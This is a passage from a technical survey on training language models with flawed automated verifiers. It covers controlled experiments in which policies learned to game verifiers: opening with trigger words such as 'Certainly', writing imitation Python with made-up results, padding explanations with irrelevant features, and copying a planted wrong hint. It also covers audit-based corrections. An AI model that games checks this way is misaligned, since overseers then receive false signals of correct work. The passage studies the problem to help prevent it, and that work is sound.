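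Missing or altered conditions are harder to find because the resulting theorem can still make sense. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a manuscript from OpenAI about a two-dimensional geometric object. The accompanying Lean theorem omits the requirement of two dimensions, as OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation. Dropping a condition from a theorem's assumptions makes the theorem more general, and possibly false, whereas dropping it from an object that the theorem claims to exist makes the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

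Qiu and colleagues tested whether language models can find such mismatches in 197 examples from 18 Lean projects. The best of six models, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7% of the time, while calling every example a mismatch would have scored 56%. This accuracy is somewhat uncertain because GPT-6 Astra supplied the first set of labels and a human reviewed only the cases that model was unsure about.

Careful human review may take less work than the size of these projects suggests. The main theorem in a Lean project on Brownian motion depends on a network of 227 definitions and results, but a reviewer needs to read only 14 of them after a tool removes those used only in the proof. Reviewing statements this way is practical for one important theorem, but much less so for the thousands in a training set.

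## Controlled experiments on training with a flawed verifier

In most of the cases so far, researchers noticed a verifier's errors only after a policy had exploited them, so they could not measure how much harm each error had done. Controlled experiments use tasks where a program can compute the exact answer. Researchers deliberately weaken the verifier, train a policy on its verdicts, and also score every output with an exact verifier not used in training. This lets them track the proxy reward and the true reward separately.

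A verifier's error rate is a poor guide to how much its errors harm training. Frequent random errors may only slow training, while errors that affect few outputs at first can ruin a policy if they follow a pattern the policy can learn.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong output with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b, whatever the output contains. The average rewards are

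right output: 1 − b
wrong output: a
difference: 1 − a − b

With a perfect verifier, right outputs earn 1 more than wrong ones. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, a right output earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so the difference falls to 0.7. Training still moves in the right direction on average, but with a weaker signal. False positives reinforce wrong outputs, but different ones each time, so these mistakes mostly cancel over many rounds. If the two error rates add up to 1, the verdict carries no information. Above 1, wrong outputs earn more on average than right ones, so training favours them. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of RLVR with noisy verifiers around this difference in average reward.

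Anyone who knows the two error rates can undo the bias. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose a "backward" correction that replaces the observed reward r with one whose average equals the true reward. Solving the equations above gives

corrected reward = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

With the same rates, an acceptance counts as 1.14 and a rejection as −0.29. A right output averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0. GRPO's rescaling would cancel this correction if it came first, so the correction has to be applied after that step. The "forward" correction needs only the false negative rate, which a small language model can estimate by rechecking some rejected outputs.

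In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats. With real verifiers, the gains were only 1 to 3 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026) also estimates how often rewards flip and corrects for it. Neither method has been tested on errors that a policy can exploit, and neither seems likely to help with them, because the verifier gives an exploit the same verdict as a correct answer.

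### One kind of wrong answer that always passes

Suppose the verifier judges every output correctly except for one recognisable kind of wrong output, which it always accepts. At the start, 20% of a policy's outputs are right, 4% are wrong in this way, and 76% are wrong in other ways. The verifier accepts 4 of every 80 wrong outputs, a false positive rate of 5%, so the formula for random errors predicts almost normal learning.

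Wrong outputs that the verifier accepts receive the same reward as correct ones. If training makes both more common in the same proportion until the rejected outputs disappear, the policy ends up correct 83% of the time. The false positive rate rises from 5% to 100%, because the verifier accepts every wrong output that remains. All advantages are then zero, so learning stops. The policy can end up far less accurate if the exploit is easier to learn than the task, for example because one phrase gets wrong outputs accepted on every prompt.

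Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with verifiers that each had one deliberate fault. The table gives the percentage of right answers on new sums:

| Fault in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
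| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common formula style | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected a formula style, the policy dropped that style and then learned normally. Even a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English did not stop training. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

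Systematic false positives caused training to plateau or collapse. With the 10% tolerance, the policy learned to give answers close to the correct value, and by about step 50 the verifier accepted nearly every output. Scientific verifiers often allow a tolerance, although this problem would matter less in a field where an approximate value is good enough.

When the word that fooled the verifier was "Certainly", the policy opened with it and usually went on to solve the problem. Its responses always passed, so training did not reward it for becoming more reliable. Qwen could still solve 90% of the questions within 16 attempts, about the same as after normal training. When the word was "python", the policy wrote imitation Python code and made up the result. For the sum above, it gave −33.05 instead of 79.637. It solved only 4% of the questions within 16 attempts.

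### Predicting a plateau or a collapse

To find out why the two words had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues calculated a *conditional advantage* for each pattern. This is the average advantage, under the exact verifier, of the outputs that contain it. Suppose two of four outputs are right, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A phrase that appears in both right outputs and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of +1/3. The researchers then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as the trigger for a false positive. Four of them illustrate the results:

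| Phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Training plateaus when a phrase tends to accompany right answers, but collapses when the phrase tends to accompany wrong answers and is common enough at the start. The policy trained on "reason step by" ended up repeating its prompt. If a phrase that tends to accompany wrong answers is rarer, as "let me verify" was, right answers without it become dominant before the policy learns to exploit it.

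An instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" trained normally with the same verifier that ruined the other two models, so the harm depends on the policy as well as the verifier.

A verifier with a lower overall error rate can even lead to worse results. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right value, it made fewer errors at first than when it accepted them on both sides, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. The one-sided range probably pushed the policy towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

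False positives are also more dangerous when they are consistent. When "python" triggered acceptance only 80% of the time, the policies no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% they ignored the trigger and learned almost normally. In these runs, a right answer always earned a reward of 1, while a wrong one with the trigger averaged 0.8 or 0.5. A deterministic tool makes the same mistake every time, so a wrong answer that exploits the mistake earns as much as a right one.

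### Explanations that cite too much

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied a task in which the policy must explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request. The system uses ten features, such as the user's role and the destination. Suppose a rule blocks interns from sending data to public websites. If an intern tries to do so, the role and destination are enough to settle the decision, and the user's earlier violations are irrelevant.

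The features can combine in 124,416 ways, so a program can check every combination and find every minimal set of features that guarantees the decision. The exact verifier compares these sets with the features an explanation cites. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal set, and recall is the share of the best-matching set that the explanation covers. The true reward is the F1 score of the two, with deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision.

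Before training, the researchers measured each weakened verifier's *selection error*. They took pairs of explanations with different true rewards and recorded how often the verifier scored the worse one higher, counting a tie as half an error.

| Verifier | What it rewards | Selection error |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | Stating the right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.504 |
| Sufficiency | Citing enough features to guarantee the decision | 0.208 |
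| Stale | Matching the reasons under an old set of rules, with one rule missing | 0.042 |

If the missing rule is the most influential of the eight, the stale verifier also gets the decision wrong in 10.11% of all cases. This figure is not comparable with the selection errors.

Arunkumar and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each verifier. In these runs, the stale verifier was missing one rule from each training rule set. Where the table gives two values, they come from two random seeds:

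| Training verifier | Final proxy reward | Final true reward (0.731 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Stale | 0.619, 0.458 | 0.875, 0.840 |

(Proxy rewards come from training outputs and true rewards from 96 held-out cases.)

The sufficiency verifier has a lower selection error than the outcome-only one, but it did more damage. Citing every feature always guarantees the decision, so the policy padded its explanations with unneeded features. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 with one seed and from 5.1 to 8.6 with the other. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. It earned a proxy reward of 1.00, but its precision was 3/8, so its true reward was 0.55. The explanations also used fewer words, so a length check would have missed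 the padding.

The outcome-only verifier gave nearly every explanation the same score because they all stated the right decision. The policy received no update in 137 of the 150 steps. It finished about where it began, without the improvement that the exact verifier produced.

The stale verifier did no measurable harm. It scored whole groups of outputs too low, but GRPO-style training can still compute useful advantages if the verifier ranks the outputs correctly. The proxy reward stayed low throughout training, but the policy became about as good as those trained with the exact verifier.

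Random noise was more harmful here than in the arithmetic experiments. When the verifier misread each feature 15% of the time, the final true reward was 0.678 with one seed and 0.648 with the other, both below the starting value. With ten features, this noise affects 80% of explanations. Training was short, so a longer run might have recovered. With an earlier training recipe that used larger steps and no limit on update size, the true reward fell to 0.083 under the same noise.

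The direction of the sufficiency result is more certain than its size. The original runs ended 0.204 and 0.232 below the average for the exact verifier. Ten replication runs with different software and models all showed a shortfall, but of only 0.017 to 0.096, and the researchers could not explain why it was smaller.

Rewarding recall alone also led to padding, much as it led Dariani and colleagues' policy to call almost every tool. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding a precision term and measuring selection error before training. When a language model judged which features each explanation cited, selection error on the training rules was low (0.090), and the policy trained with that judge reached 0.865. This result comes from a single run with a single judge.

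### A training log cannot reveal accepted errors

The researchers in these experiments could compute which outputs were correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that someone without that knowledge cannot, in general, tell whether the verifier accepts wrong outputs, even from a complete training log of the prompts, outputs, verdicts and parameters.

The proof compares a situation in which every accepted output is right with one in which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so training produces the same log, and an alarm based on the log would go off equally often. A correction based only on the log has the same problem. If the right and wrong labels of the accepted outputs were swapped, a correction that had removed errors would remove right answers instead.

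The proof rules out a guarantee, but people can still notice errors in practice because they usually know something about the task whose outputs they are reading. That is how Tan could tell that the program `result := 0` solved nothing.

Moya and colleagues also worked out when accepted errors become more common among the accepted outputs. They assumed very small updates and a verifier with no false negatives. The share q of accepted errors grows when

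(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · |s_H − s_G|² > 0

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions of parameter change that make right outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs more likely, respectively. The first term is positive if favouring right outputs over rejected ones also tends to favour accepted errors over right ones. It can be negative, which protects the policy. The second term grows with q because accepted errors influence each update more when they are more common.

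In a small simulation, the effect of training on correctness depended on the share of accepted outputs that were wrong at the start. At 10%, both proxy reward and correctness rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

### How audits change the result

Moya and colleagues then tested a language model with half a billion parameters. The prompt gives six digits and a rule for replacing each one, such as 1 → 21 and 2 → 12, which turns 112122 into 212112211212. The verifier checks only the last two digits of the answer. Every prompt also contains a wrong answer as a hint, such as 122112122112. The hint's last two digits are correct, so copying it earns the full reward.

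The correction uses *audits*, which show whether an accepted output is correct. The training system uses them to estimate which parameter change would make accepted errors more likely. It removes the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate, then moves the parameters in the direction opposite to what remains. If the acceptance rate stays the same while accepted errors become rarer, correct answers must become more common.

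| Training | Accepted (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 30.5 |
| GRPO | 99.4 | 2.2 |
| GRPO, auditing every accepted output | 98.9 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, auditing half | 99.1 | 93.9 |
| GRPO, auditing a quarter | 99.5 | 95.2 |

Without audits, the policy learned to copy the hint almost every time. Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs, an average of 72 audits per run, preserved nearly all the benefit of auditing every one. A simpler correction without the adjustment for acceptance improved more slowly at first but finished slightly higher, at 98.4% with full auditing.

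The task made both the problem and its correction easier to produce than usual. Supervised training had taught the model to copy the hint in some cases and calculate the answer in others, so the correction only had to change how often the model did each. The audits were also free of errors. In materials science, a comparable audit could require searching for missing competing phases, as the work on crystals showed.

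Egashira and colleagues tried the simpler approach of replacing the faulty verifier with the exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact verifier on one step in ten largely prevented the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything and had no influence, so the policy learned from the exact one.

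### A weak test suite that did little harm

The experiments described so far used faults that researchers designed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied errors that already existed in MBPP, a set of Python exercises with about three tests each. Another project had written about 105 extra tests per exercise. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 exercises, one with the original tests as the reward and the other with the extra tests. Zhang registered the main comparison before collecting the data.

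Training with the original tests gave a reward 8.37 points higher than training with the extra tests, but on held-out exercises the policy trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher. The weaker original tests are unlikely to have lowered the held-out score by more than 0.75 points. However, training improved scores by only about two points, so the weaker tests could still have reduced the gain by around a third.

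The policy did not learn to exploit gaps in the tests. False positives were no more common late in training than early on. The exercise with the most persistent false positives produced 55 clearly wrong programs, all different, so there was no single output, like "python", for the policy to learn to repeat. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes. Larger models or longer training could give a different result.

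A low-compute check before training predicted where the false positives would occur. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and calculated the share that failed the extra tests among those that passed the original ones. This share correlated strongly (0.80) with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives during training. Moya and colleagues' proof does not rule out this prediction, because the extra tests supply information that the training log lacks.

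The extra tests also gave some wrong results. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and found that only about 48% were definitely wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as a faulty test, an invalid input or a time limit.

### Where the studies disagree

Gupta and Joshi conclude that many apparent contradictions come from comparing different kinds of error. For example, flipping the rewards on a random 40% of questions lowered one model's score on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Other researchers used the model's own wrong answers as references, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A model is likely to repeat its own mistakes, so training on these references consistently rewards them.

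Whether more computing power can make up for random errors is less clear. Rad and colleagues predict in theory that these errors affect how fast a model learns but not its final result. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tested this on school mathematics problems and found that a gap in accuracy remained even with many more outputs per question. Gupta and Joshi point out that the prediction assumes training without a KL penalty. With one, the policy can settle at a lower level, and longer training may not help.

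Researchers also disagree about which random error does more harm. Rad and colleagues found false positives more harmful in code generation, while the study of school mathematics found false negatives more harmful, according to Arunkumar and colleagues. GRPO's division by the standard deviation suggests one possible reason. The table shows the average difference in advantage between right and wrong outputs in a large group:

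| Right outputs | Perfect verifier | 30% false positives | 30% false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.45 | 2.74 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 2.74 | 1.45 |

False positives weaken the training signal more when the policy is usually wrong, and false negatives weaken it more when the policy is usually right. In the code experiments, even the policy trained without noise scored only 20.8%, which fits this pattern. Egashira and colleagues' results fit the pattern for OLMo but not for Qwen, so it can be only part of the explanation.

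Entirely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, even though they should teach a policy nothing. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2 models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse. The Qwen model may have been trained on the test problems, because it could complete 54.6% of them when given the first 60% of the text. Others attribute the gain to the way the training algorithm limits updates, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

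This matters for the wider evidence because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in the survey used a Qwen model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped 30% of its rewards, a level at which the simple formula predicts only slower learning. Egashira and colleagues generated new sums for every run and saw the same broad pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses in OLMo, so their results are less vulnerable to this problem.
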